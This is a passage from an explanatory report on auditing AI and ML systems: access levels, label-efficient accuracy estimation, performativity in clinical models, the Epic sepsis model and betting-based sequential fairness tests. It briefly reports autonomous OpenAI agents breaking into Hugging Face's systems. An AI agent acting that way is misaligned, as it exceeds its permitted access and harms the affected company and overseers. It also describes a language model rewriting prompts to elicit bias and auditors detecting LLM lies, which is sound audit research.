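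The researchers conclude that audits of outputs alone are insufficient. But they added the difference at five to forty times its average size, so the experiment shows that the model could use racial information, not that it normally does. Another of their tests is more relevant in practice. A second language model rewrote the prompt until the first became biased against Black applicants, even though the prompt didn't openly ask for bias. A lender that edits its prompt should therefore repeat the paired queries.

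Documents and interviews cover the decisions and procedures around the model. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that the student lender Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), Earnest also used "knockout rules" to reject some applicants early, and its underwriters allegedly often bypassed the models without clear standards or records. Someone who only queried the model would have seen none of this. But written policies and staff recollections may not match practice. Earnest's policies, for example, required senior oversight of exceptions despite the alleged bypassing. The auditor should therefore check policies and recollections against case files.

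### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. An auditor can't try every possible input, so queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out. Queries to the whole system also don't let the auditor study the model separately from the filters around it. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards failure, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that the developer suppressed come back. Outside-the-box information helps the auditor choose what to test.

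Cen and Alur argue that auditors should get at least black-box access. Models that share training data, a training procedure or an architecture can still differ, so none of these is enough to determine how a particular model behaves. Queries give direct evidence about the model being audited. They are also cheaper, and the same test still works when the developer changes the architecture. They expose fewer trade secrets too, although Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues suggest in their blog post *Auditing AI* that queries be capped, because unlimited queries could in theory let someone reconstruct the model.

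The two positions are closer than they look, because both support giving auditors more access when an audit has to establish more. Cen and Alur concede that black-box access is not always sufficient, since it reveals nothing about the developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues do not dispute black-box access as a minimum, since their white-box access includes the ability to query the system.

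Cen and Alur differ from Casper and colleagues on how much access to grant auditors beyond queries. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the whole development process, and they want a reason for each kind of access added. Casper and colleagues would address worries about secrecy with safeguards, such as letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights.

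The better default level of access seems to depend on the claim being audited. An impact ratio depends only on outputs, so Cen and Alur are probably right that an audit under New York's hiring law requires only queries and knowledge of the applicant pool. But no finite number of queries could establish that no prompt will make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, so Casper and colleagues' argument for greater access is stronger for that kind of claim.

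Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this dependence by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying the access to the audited model, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. Cen is an author of both papers.

The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions, using 1,650 small classifiers. For all but the smallest auditing networks, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs.

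The second task was to detect whether a developer had replaced the model's response with its response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries they made. Access to the model's internals helped most.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. The score is the probability that the auditor rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals, the score averaged 0.90. With 100 transcripts and one internal layer it was 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and one layer it was 0.98. Access to more layers added almost nothing. On kinds of lies the auditor had not trained on, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access, and more access sometimes lowered the score.

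These experiments support choosing the level of access to fit the claim, and they suggest that an auditor who is refused the weights can sometimes compensate with more queries. The exact number of extra queries needed probably won't carry over to real audits. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs, and the auditing networks learned from examples with known answers, which a real auditor may not have.

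In practice, auditors often take the access they can get. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, so they lacked even the query access that Cen and Alur set as a minimum. Brundage and colleagues set the same minimum for audits of frontier developers, with generous query limits, and would add material such as incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs.

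A firm that rents its model typically holds the logs and prompts but not the weights or training data, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). The paper calls this "grey-box" access, whereas Casper and colleagues use that term for partial access to a model's internals. An audit agreement should therefore list the items the auditor will receive. If the claim concerns both the lender's decisions and the provider's training, the auditor needs an agreement with each.

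### From the question to the method

| Question | Method | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the decision change if one attribute were different? | Paired queries | Black-box | Misses effects that come through other attributes |
| How often is the system right on a defined task? | Test set with known answers | Black-box, plus correct answers | Test cases may differ from real ones or appear in the training data |
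| Do groups receive different decisions in real use? | Analysis of decision logs | Outside-the-box: logs and group membership | Does not show the cause |
| Are predicted risks accurate for each group? | Logs matched with outcomes | Outside-the-box: scores and outcomes | No outcomes for rejected applicants |
| How does a feed respond to a user's age or behaviour? | Simulated accounts | Black-box, through ordinary accounts | Behaviour may be unrealistic, and the platform may detect it |
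| What do real users see? | Donated data | Users' consent | Volunteers may be untypical, and their own choices affect what they see |
| Did the developer use poor data or a harmful objective? | Inspection of code and training data | Outside-the-box | Does not establish how the final model behaves |
| Could the model use information that its outputs don't reveal? | Inspection of activations, or further training | White-box | Showing that it could does not show that it does |
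| Do staff or other rules change the result? | Documents, interviews and case files | Outside-the-box | Accounts may be incomplete or wrong |

### One budget and three options

Suppose the lender's auditor can afford only one of three options (the figures are again invented):

- **Paired queries:** 20,000 pairs that change an applicant's status from salaried to self-employed.
- **Log analysis:** the records of the 36,000 loans approved between January and June 2025, whose first-year outcomes the lender now has.
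- **New labels:** repayment records, bought from a credit bureau, for 1,000 applicants whom the lender rejected and who then borrowed elsewhere.

The auditor should choose the logs to test the lender's claim to its regulator, which has a tolerance of one percentage point in every region. With six regions of equal size, each has 6,000 loans. If about 4% default, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 6,000), or 0.5 points. A region with a measured gap of 0.3 points would then meet the claim, since the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.8 points. A measured gap of 0.8 points would be inconclusive, since the interval would run from 0.3 to 1.3 points.

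Neither of the other options could test this claim. The paired queries produce no data on defaults, and the new labels cover people the lender did not lend to. Even if the auditor bought 1,000 labels for approved loans instead, each region would have about 167, giving a margin of error of 3 points, three times the tolerance.

If the concern is instead that the model marks people down for being self-employed, the auditor should use paired queries. Suppose switching applicants to self-employed turns 600 approvals into rejections and 100 rejections into approvals. Self-employment then lowers the approval rate by 2.5 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. The logs could not isolate this effect as cleanly, because self-employed applicants also differ from others in income and in other ways. However, the queries don't show whether self-employed people are riskier.

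To check the claim that the model does not overstate the risk of the self-employed people it rejects, the auditor needs the new labels, because the lender has no repayment records for those people. Suppose the auditor buys 1,000 labels, all for self-employed applicants. The model predicted that 12% of them would default, but only 70 did, which is a rate of 7% with a margin of error of 1.6 points. So 1,000 labels are enough to detect a five-point error in one group, although they were too few to check a one-point tolerance in six regions. The result still needs some caution, because the applicants who found another lender may be safer than those who did not. Since labels are scarce, which ones the auditor buys matters as much as how many.

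### When methods disagree

Methods are worth combining when one can check the main weakness of another. For the lender, the most useful combination is probably paired queries and logs, because the queries isolate the model's response to one attribute while the logs cover everything that happens to real applicants. Any disagreement between the two helps to locate the problem.

Suppose paired queries show that an applicant's region makes no difference, but the logs show that the lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from the north and 480 of 1,000 from the south. The auditor should first compare the regions at each stage of the process. If a knockout rule rejects 100 northern applicants and 280 southern ones before the model scores anyone, the model scores the remaining 900 and 720 and approves two-thirds of each group. The whole gap then comes from the rule, so retraining the model would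 not remove it.

If the gap arises in the model, other inputs that vary by region are the likely cause. The auditor can compare predicted and actual defaults in each region. If southern borrowers default less often than predicted, the model overstates their risk. If they default as predicted, the gap may reflect a real difference in risk, at least among the people who received loans. The auditor should also check that the queries went to the version of the model that made the logged decisions, and that the paired applications resembled real ones, for instance by building new pairs from the logs.

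Conversely, paired queries may show that the model penalises southern applicants while the logs show equal approval rates, perhaps because loan officers notice the penalty and override it. In that case, approval rates would become unequal if the lender removed the officers to save money.

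## Measuring accuracy when true outcomes are scarce, late or changed by the model

Auditors need labels to measure a model's accuracy from decision logs or test sets. For a model in use, labels are often late, missing or expensive, and sometimes the model's predictions have changed them.

### Late, missing and expensive labels

An auditor who can't wait a year for the lender's outcomes might include loans less than a year old and count every borrower who has not yet defaulted as a non-defaulter. Suppose 4% of borrowers default within a year, spread evenly over the twelve months. Loans with six months of history will show a default rate of 2%, and a perfectly accurate model will seem to predict twice as many defaults as happen. The auditor can correct for this by using older loans to estimate what share of a year's defaults occur in the first six months. This works only if the timing of defaults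 has stayed the same, which is doubtful in a recession.

Rejected applicants are a harder problem because waiting won't show whether they would have defaulted. Each month the lender approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 240 (4%) of those approved default. The default rate for all applicants would be 2.4% if none of the 4,000 rejected applicants would have defaulted, and 42.4% if all of them would have. More data on approved borrowers cannot narrow this range, and credit bureau records on rejected applicants who borrowed elsewhere narrow it only somewhat.

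The most reliable solution is to lend to a random sample of the people the model would reject. About 200 such loans would be enough to estimate a default rate of around 15% to within five percentage points. About 30 of them would default, so the lender can estimate the cost in advance. If loan officers pick the most promising applicants instead, the sample will again be too favourable.

Other labels are available immediately but cost money. Suppose the lender also rents a language model that reads bank statements and records whether each applicant has a regular income. An experienced underwriter can check the answers, but each one takes 15 minutes.

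### How many labels an error rate needs

A simple random sample needs about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*² labels to estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *m* at 95% confidence. For an error rate near 10% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 864 labels. At 15 minutes per label, the underwriter would need 216 hours. Halving the margin to one point would require four times as many labels.

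The auditor has to guess *p*, the true error rate, before starting. If *p* is 20%, a margin of 2 points requires 1,537 labels. The number required is highest when *p* is 50%, at 2,401, so 2,401 labels are enough for any error rate.

Measuring accuracy for a small group takes a much larger random sample. Self-employed people make up 5% of the lender's applicants, so a random sample of 864 would include only about 43 of them, and the margin of error for that group would be about 9 points. To get 864 self-employed applicants by simple random sampling, the underwriter would have to check about 17,300 statements.

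The auditor should instead sample the group separately, with 864 self-employed applicants and 864 others. Suppose the underwriter finds errors for 20% of the self-employed and 9.5% of the others. Weighting each rate by that group's share of applicants gives an overall error rate of 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 9.5%, or about 10%. Without the weights, the 1,728 labels would give 14.75%, because the self-employed make up half the sample but only 5% of applicants. The auditor has to know who belongs to the group before sampling, which is often impossible for race.

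### Getting more from each label

Separate sampling can also make the overall estimate more precise. In *stratified sampling*, the auditor divides the cases into strata, samples each at random and combines the results. If stratum *h* contains a share *W*ₕ of all cases and has an error rate *e*ₕ, the overall error rate is Σ *W*ₕ*e*ₕ. To use labels most efficiently, the auditor allocates them in proportion to *W*ₕ√(*e*ₕ(1 − *e*ₕ)), so large strata and those with error rates closer to 50% get more labels.

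Suppose the language model is confident about 80% of statements and wrong on 4% of those, but unsure about the rest and wrong on 34% of them. The overall error rate is again 10%. The efficient plan needs about 608 labels instead of 864, with 229 of them from the unsure stratum. If the auditor plans with bad guesses of the two error rates, the estimate is less precise but not biased.

*Active sampling* applies the same idea to individual cases. The auditor gives each case *i* its own probability π*ᵢ* of being labelled, with higher probabilities where errors seem more likely. The estimated error rate is (1/*N*) Σ *eᵢ*/π*ᵢ*, where *N* is the total number of cases, the sum runs over the labelled ones, and *eᵢ* is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. An error in a case that had a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten errors. Every case needs some chance of selection, but very small chances make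 the estimate unstable, because a single error in a case that was unlikely to be selected can count as a thousand.

The auditor can also have a second model do most of the labelling. *Prediction-powered inference* combines many model-made labels with a few true ones, which correct the second model's bias:

estimated error rate = (1/*N*) Σ *fⱼ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*yᵢ* − *fᵢ*)

Here *f* is 1 if the second model finds an error, and *y* is 1 if the underwriter does. The first sum covers the *N* statements that only the second model checks, and the second sum covers the *n* statements that both the model and the underwriter check.

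Suppose the second model checks 20,000 statements and flags 11% of them. On a separate random sample of 300, it flags six correct statements and misses three errors that the underwriter finds. The correction is (3 − 6)/300, or −1 point, so the estimate is 10%. The variance of *y* − *f* is 0.0299 and the variance of *f* is 0.0979, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0299/300 + 0.0979/20,000), or 2.0 points. Without the second model, the same margin would require 864 expert labels instead of 300. The margin is approximate because the sample contains only nine disagreements.

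The saving depends on how often the second model agrees with the expert. If they disagree on more than about 9% of statements, the margin is wider than if the auditor had ignored the second model. Auditors often multiply *f* by a weight between 0 and 1 in both sums to rely less on a poor second model.

The expert-labelled cases must also come from the same population and period as the rest. This makes the method less useful for loan defaults. The newest loans with full outcomes are a year old, so the correction would reflect last year's errors.

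### Estimates without any labels

Some methods use no new labels, and each relies on an assumption instead. The simplest adjusts for a change in the mix of inputs. If the auditor knows the error rate for each group of applicants, as in the earlier example of long and short credit histories, they can predict the new overall rate by weighting each group's rate by its new share of applicants. This assumes that the error rate within each group has not changed. That assumption was false for American subprime mortgages after 2000, so reweighting by credit score would have missed the rise in defaults.

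Another method estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. If the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% risk of default, the auditor expects 40 defaults. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers, the expected error rate is the average of 1 − *c*, where *c* is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. These estimates are reliable only if the model is still *calibrated*, meaning that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If a recession doubles every borrower's risk before any of the inputs change, the estimate stays at 40 defaults, but about 80 borrowers will default.

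An auditor can also compare a model with others that do the same task. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology system that uses a model's agreement with five others to signal low confidence in real time. This method relies on the models making different mistakes. If images from a new scanner cause all six to make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

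Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2021) conclude in *MLDEMON* that a change in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy. Their method therefore uses signs of input change only to decide how often to request labels. It scores how unusual the recent inputs are, ranks that score against all earlier ones, and requests labels more often when the rank is higher. It also limits the gap between labels, so an expert still checks some cases when the inputs look normal. If the auditor only needs to know whether accuracy is above a required level, the method requests fewer labels while its estimate is far from that level.

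Ginart and colleagues compared MLDEMON with labelling at fixed intervals and with labelling only when an alarm goes off. They used eight data streams, including spam filtering, rain forecasts in Australia and face recognition as more people wore masks. MLDEMON had the best trade-off between the number of labels and error in 19 of 24 comparisons. With few labels, its average error was about 20% lower than that of the alarm-only method. Only three of the streams had natural drift. The researchers created drift in three others by changing the mix of cases, and the last two were synthetic.

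The mathematical guarantee assumes gradual drift, with the distribution of cases changing by at most Δ at each step. To keep the average error of the accuracy estimate at ε, the labelling rate must be roughly proportional to Δ/ε³, so halving the tolerated error takes about eight times as many labels. In the worst case, no method can do much better, and labelling at fixed intervals does equally well. The alarm-only method has no useful guarantee.

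MLDEMON assumes that drift is gradual, which would not hold if a supplier replaced its model overnight. It also assumes that correct labels arrive immediately, so it is suitable for the bank statements but not for the loans.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate statistical tests for changes in the data and falls in performance, using methods that need few labels. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

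### When a prediction changes the outcome

All of these methods treat a label, once it arrives, as a fair test of the prediction, but sometimes the prediction has affected the label. Suppose a model warns that 100 patients will go into septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 60 of them would do so without treatment. Clinicians treat all 100 and prevent two-thirds of the cases, so 20 patients go into shock. In the records, 80 of the 100 alerts look false, although only 40 were. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes such a model as a victim of its own success. An auditor who compared the records from before and after deployment might recommend switching the model off.

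A deployed model can change the outcomes it predicts, which researchers call *performativity*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Changing the model therefore changes the data on which the auditor will judge it. The effect can also make a prediction come true. If a lender charges more interest to borrowers the model rates as riskier, the higher payments may cause some of the defaults it predicted.

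Before anyone trains or deploys a model, it may be possible to test whether its predictions would change outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test that takes place during data labelling.

### Deciding what to monitor

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) defines what an auditor should measure in this situation. Its example is a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, the clinician either books a follow-up appointment within five days (*a* = 1) or does not (*a* = 0).

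*Y*(*a*) is what would happen to a patient under choice *a*, so *Y*(0) = 1 means the patient would return if no follow-up were booked. The *positive predictive value without follow-up* is the probability that *Y*(0) = 1 among patients for whom the model predicts a return without follow-up. This differs from the share of those patients who do return, because clinicians book follow-ups for many of them. If clinicians tend to book follow-ups for patients at high predicted risk, the records make the model's positive predictions look less reliable than they are and its negative predictions more reliable.

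One solution is to randomise the treatment and reweight the results. Suppose the model flags 500 frail patients and 500 others, and the hospital randomly withholds follow-up from 10% of the frail patients and 50% of the others. Without follow-up, 40 of the 50 frail patients and 100 of the 250 others return. The raw share is 140 of 300, or 47%. Dividing each group's returns by its chance of having follow-up withheld gives 40/0.1 + 100/0.5, or 600 returns among the 1,000 flagged patients, so the positive predictive value is 60%.

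Reweighting requires every kind of patient to have some chance of each treatment, a condition called *positivity*. The lender's 8% threshold violates it because the lender has no outcomes above the threshold to reweight.

Without randomisation, the auditor must also assume *conditional exchangeability*, which means that no unrecorded factor affects both the treatment and the outcome. For example, living alone might raise a patient's risk but be missing from the records. If clinicians book follow-ups for patients who live alone, the patients without follow-up will be at lower risk than followed-up patients with the same records. The auditor cannot use the data to test whether the assumption holds.

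Feng and colleagues compare six designs, formed from three criteria and two sources of data:

| What must stay true | Assumptions with randomised treatment | Assumptions with ordinary records |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values stay above a set level | Positivity | Positivity and conditional exchangeability |
| Predictive values stay above a set level in each named subgroup | Positivity | Positivity and conditional exchangeability |
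| Predicted risks are not too extreme for any subgroup | None | Conditional exchangeability |

Using ordinary records for the first two criteria also requires a preliminary study of how clinicians respond to the model. The third criterion does not require this study because it compares each prediction with the outcome under the treatment the patient received. But it is harder to interpret, and an alarm may mean only that the model was badly calibrated from the start.

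The simulations ran each design for 4,000 time steps with a 10% chance of a false alarm, and risk rose suddenly after the 500th patient. The 12 scenarios varied the size of the rise, the patients it affected and whether it occurred with or without follow-up. A seventh design, which ignored performativity, was the fastest to raise an alarm when risk rose for everyone but among the slowest in other scenarios. Its speed when risk rose for everyone was partly due to deployment itself, which had already lowered the observed positive predictive value.

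Of the designs that allowed for performativity, those using the third criterion were consistently the most likely to detect the change. Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up but slowed it when the change affected those without, because ordinary practice left more patients without follow-up than randomisation did and so produced more data on them.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the third criterion with ordinary records is a reasonable choice for this model. They leave simulating violations of their assumptions to future work, so this conclusion depends on the hospital recording everything that influences treatment.

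*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that the simpler approach of monitoring only untreated patients can be valid if the auditor compares patients with the same predicted risk. For example, if 50 untreated patients each had a predicted risk of 30%, about 15 should become ill. The approach also requires either that conditional exchangeability holds or that the bias in who goes untreated stays constant over time.

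Their simulations also show that clinicians' trust in a model can delay or prevent detection of its decline. When the model became less accurate mainly for high-risk patients, detection took longer the more closely clinicians followed it, because fewer of those patients went untreated. When trust was high, a reweighting method never detected the decline, even though it used the true treatment probabilities.

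Their own method raised an alarm in late 2020 when applied to a real model of nausea after surgery. Such an alarm does not identify its cause, but they suggest several possibilities, including changes in the patients during the pandemic and in how the hospital gave anti-nausea drugs.

### Withholding the score

A hospital can withhold the model's score for some patients instead of randomising treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes keeping such a group, called a *holdout set*. The score does not influence these patients' outcomes, so the hospital can use them to update the model. A larger holdout set makes the updated model more accurate but leaves more patients without the benefit of a score. The paper gives methods for finding the best size.

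Randomly withholding the score measures something different from randomising treatment. If a hospital withholds the score at random, comparing the two groups shows whether using the model improves patients' health. The comparison does not directly show how many flagged patients would become ill without treatment, because clinicians still treat patients in the holdout set on their own judgment. To measure the predictions' accuracy, an auditor needs randomised treatment or the assumptions that replace it.

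*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that a better average result may not justify withholding scores, particularly without patients' consent. But it accepts that a holdout set may be the only workable way to update a model if the hospital has not recorded how clinicians responded to the scores. Randomisation is also easier to justify when less is at stake. *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) suggests that hospitals may be willing to randomise anti-nausea drugs because nausea after surgery is not life-threatening. Withholding sepsis treatment at random would be much harder to defend. The lender's equivalent of a holdout set is the random sample of loans to people it would otherwise reject, which costs money but withholds nothing from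 anyone.

### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by the health records company Epic, shows how much these choices can matter. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it before *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, and the model calculated a new score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%).

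The model's *area under the curve* (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen case with sepsis higher than one without, so guessing would give 0.5. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged hospitalisations (843 of 6,971) involved sepsis. The model caught just 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, the patients an alert could have helped most.

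Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about the label. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

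A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospitals showed that measured accuracy also depends on when the predictions were made. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients with sepsis above others 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% for scores made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for scores made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs, such as tests and treatments, that clinicians already thought the patient might have sepsis. An auditor should therefore count only predictions made early enough to be useful.

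Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the new version to its own past patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

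False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's could get very different results.

The model may also have influenced the labels in this study, this time in its favour. A patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do both. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the measured accuracy, but note that sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version went live and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

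The stable total is reassuring but not conclusive, because clinicians could have diagnosed different patients without changing it. If the alerts influenced who was diagnosed, the bias would favour the new version, since only that version was sending alerts during the study. Running both versions silently would have avoided this problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

The new version was better on every measure at all four health systems, so it is probably an improvement, although the size of the gain is uncertain. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using it, according to Epic, while more than 100 still used the original.

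## Testing again and again without false alarms

Suppose the lender's model approves northern and southern applicants at the same rate, and an auditor tests each month's new applications for a difference at the 5% level. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of no false alarms in twelve independent tests is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the chance of at least one within a year is 46%. Over five years it is 95%.

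An auditor who adds each month's data to the earlier data and tests the total has a similar problem. Because each test reuses the earlier data, false alarms accumulate more slowly, but they still accumulate. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial with 20 looks at the accumulating data. Uncorrected tests with a nominal 2.5% false-alarm rate had an actual rate of 13% to 15%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who tests after every observation without correction, and never stops, is certain to reject a true claim eventually.

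Stopping an audit when the result looks bad makes false alarms more likely. A gap that arose by chance would usually shrink with more data, but an auditor who stops at the first significant result never collects that data. The reported gap is also too large on average, because the auditor stopped when it happened to be wide.

### A bet against the model

An *anytime-valid test* keeps its false-alarm guarantee however often the auditor checks the results and whenever the auditor stops. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, build one from a betting game. The null hypothesis (the claim the auditor tries to refute) is that the model's average output is the same for two groups. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against this hypothesis.

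At each step the auditor takes one applicant from each group and records the model's outputs, *Y*₀ and *Y*₁, which are 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. These are two different people, unlike the matched applications in a paired query. Before seeing the outputs, the bettor chooses a stake λ, which is positive if she expects the first group to do better and negative if she expects the second to. Her wealth then changes as follows:

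new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(*Y*₀ − *Y*₁))

With λ = 0.2, her wealth rises by 20% if the model approves only the northern applicant and falls by 20% if it approves only the southern one. If both get the same decision, her wealth stays the same.

When the null hypothesis is true, *Y*₀ − *Y*₁ averages zero, so the multiplier averages 1 whatever stake she chose. Her expected wealth after the next pair therefore equals her current wealth. A process with this property is called a *martingale*.

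By *Ville's inequality*, a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. To see why, suppose that more than 5% of bettors in fair games started with 1, reached 20 and stopped there. Their wealth alone would push the average above 1, which cannot happen in a fair game. An auditor who rejects the null hypothesis when wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole audit.

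The best stake depends on the gap, which the auditor doesn't know. Chugg and colleagues learn the stake with Online Newton Step. The stake starts at zero and, after each pair, moves in the direction that would have earned more on that pair. The moves get smaller as evidence accumulates, and the stake stays between −½ and ½. *Optimistic Interior Point Methods for Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2025) offers another way to choose stakes. Any rule is valid if it uses only past data.

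If the data run out before the bettor's wealth reaches 20, Chugg and colleagues allow one final random draw. A bettor who ends with a wealth of 8, for example, has a 40% chance (8/20) of rejecting the null hypothesis. The draw keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 5%, but an auditor may struggle to defend a result that depended on a random number.

### How many pairs it takes

Suppose the model approves 60% of northern applicants and 50% of southern ones, and α is 0.05. It approves only the northern applicant in 30% of pairs and only the southern one in 20%. With a constant stake λ, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by 0.3 ln(1 + λ) + 0.2 ln(1 − λ) per pair. This growth is highest, about 0.0101, at λ = 0.2. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, wealth reaches 20 after roughly 300 pairs.

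Too large a stake can make the bettor lose money even when the gap is real. At λ = 0.5, log-wealth falls by 0.017 per pair, so the bettor's wealth shrinks toward zero. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that a badly chosen alternative can leave this kind of monitoring powerless.

A conventional fixed-sample test needs about 390 applicants from each region for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the gap). Betting needs about 440 pairs for the same chance. The figure of 300 pairs comes from the average growth rate, and by a normal approximation only about six in ten audits would have rejected the null hypothesis by then. The stake of 0.2 also assumes that the auditor knows the size and direction of the gap. If the direction is known, a one-sided fixed-sample test needs only about 300 applicants per region.

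A sequential test loses even more power when it has to learn the stake from the data. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives an example with 100 observations in which a conventional test has 91% power, a standard sequential test that knows the true effect has 79%, and one that has to learn the effect has 47%.

With the betting test, an auditor can stop early when the gap is large. If the approval rates are 70% and 50%, the best stake is 0.4 and wealth reaches 20 after about 73 pairs, whereas an auditor who planned a fixed sample of 390 has to collect all of it. The auditor can also continue beyond the planned number. In an example from *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), a fixed test of 2,676 cases has 95% power. A sequential test has 73% power if the auditor checks it only once, at that size, but checking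 it repeatedly as cases come in requires fewer cases on average.

Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected number of pairs is at most of the order of (1/Δ²) log(1/(Δ²α)), where Δ is the gap. Halving the gap therefore takes a little over four times as many pairs. With the constants from their proof, this bound is about 100,000 pairs in the 60%-and-50% example, so an auditor should plan the sample size by simulation instead.

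### Tolerances, uneven samples and drift

Most claims allow some gap between the two groups. For a tolerance of ε, Chugg and colleagues split the bettor's money between two games. One multiplies wealth by 1 + λ(*Y*₀ − *Y*₁ − ε), and the other swaps the two groups. The auditor rejects the claim if either game multiplies its starting money by at least 2/α, which is 40 here. With a tolerance of five points and the best constant stake, detecting the ten-point gap would take about 1,460 pairs instead of 300.

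The paper mistakenly lets λ be negative in these games. A negative stake is a bet that the gap is smaller than ε, so the bettor's wealth could grow large even when the model is perfectly fair. An auditor using this version should restrict λ to zero or above.

Another extension covers data collected for a different purpose. It reweights the cases to match the population, as active sampling does, and shrinks all the bets so that wealth cannot go negative. The bound on the testing time grows with the square of the largest weight. The sampling policy can change during the audit if each choice uses only past data. If the auditor has to estimate the population's make-up, the test also needs a bound on the estimate's error.

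In a test for drift, the null hypothesis is that the gap is zero at every step. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but detection can be slow. Suppose the model approves half of each region's applicants for 1,000 pairs while the bettor keeps her stake at 0.2, so that her log-wealth falls by about 10.2. If the ten-point gap then opens, she has to win back her losses first, and her wealth takes about 1,310 more pairs to reach 20, instead of 300. Online Newton Step reduces such losses by keeping the stake near zero while the model is fair, but it then has to adjust the stake once a gap opens. Chugg and colleagues' proof allows the delay after a late change to be as long as the fair period before it.

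This kind of test may never detect a gap that opens and then closes. After the gap closes, its average over all *n* pairs shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Durand and Wintenberger (2025) prove in *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* that the test can miss a gap whose average shrinks this quickly, however long the test runs.

### The experiments on credit, census and insurance data

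Chugg and colleagues compared betting with a conventional permutation test repeated on successive batches of data. One version of the permutation test used the same significance level for every batch. The other corrected for repetition by halving the level each time, so a 5% audit would test its first batch at 2.5% and its fifth at 0.16%.

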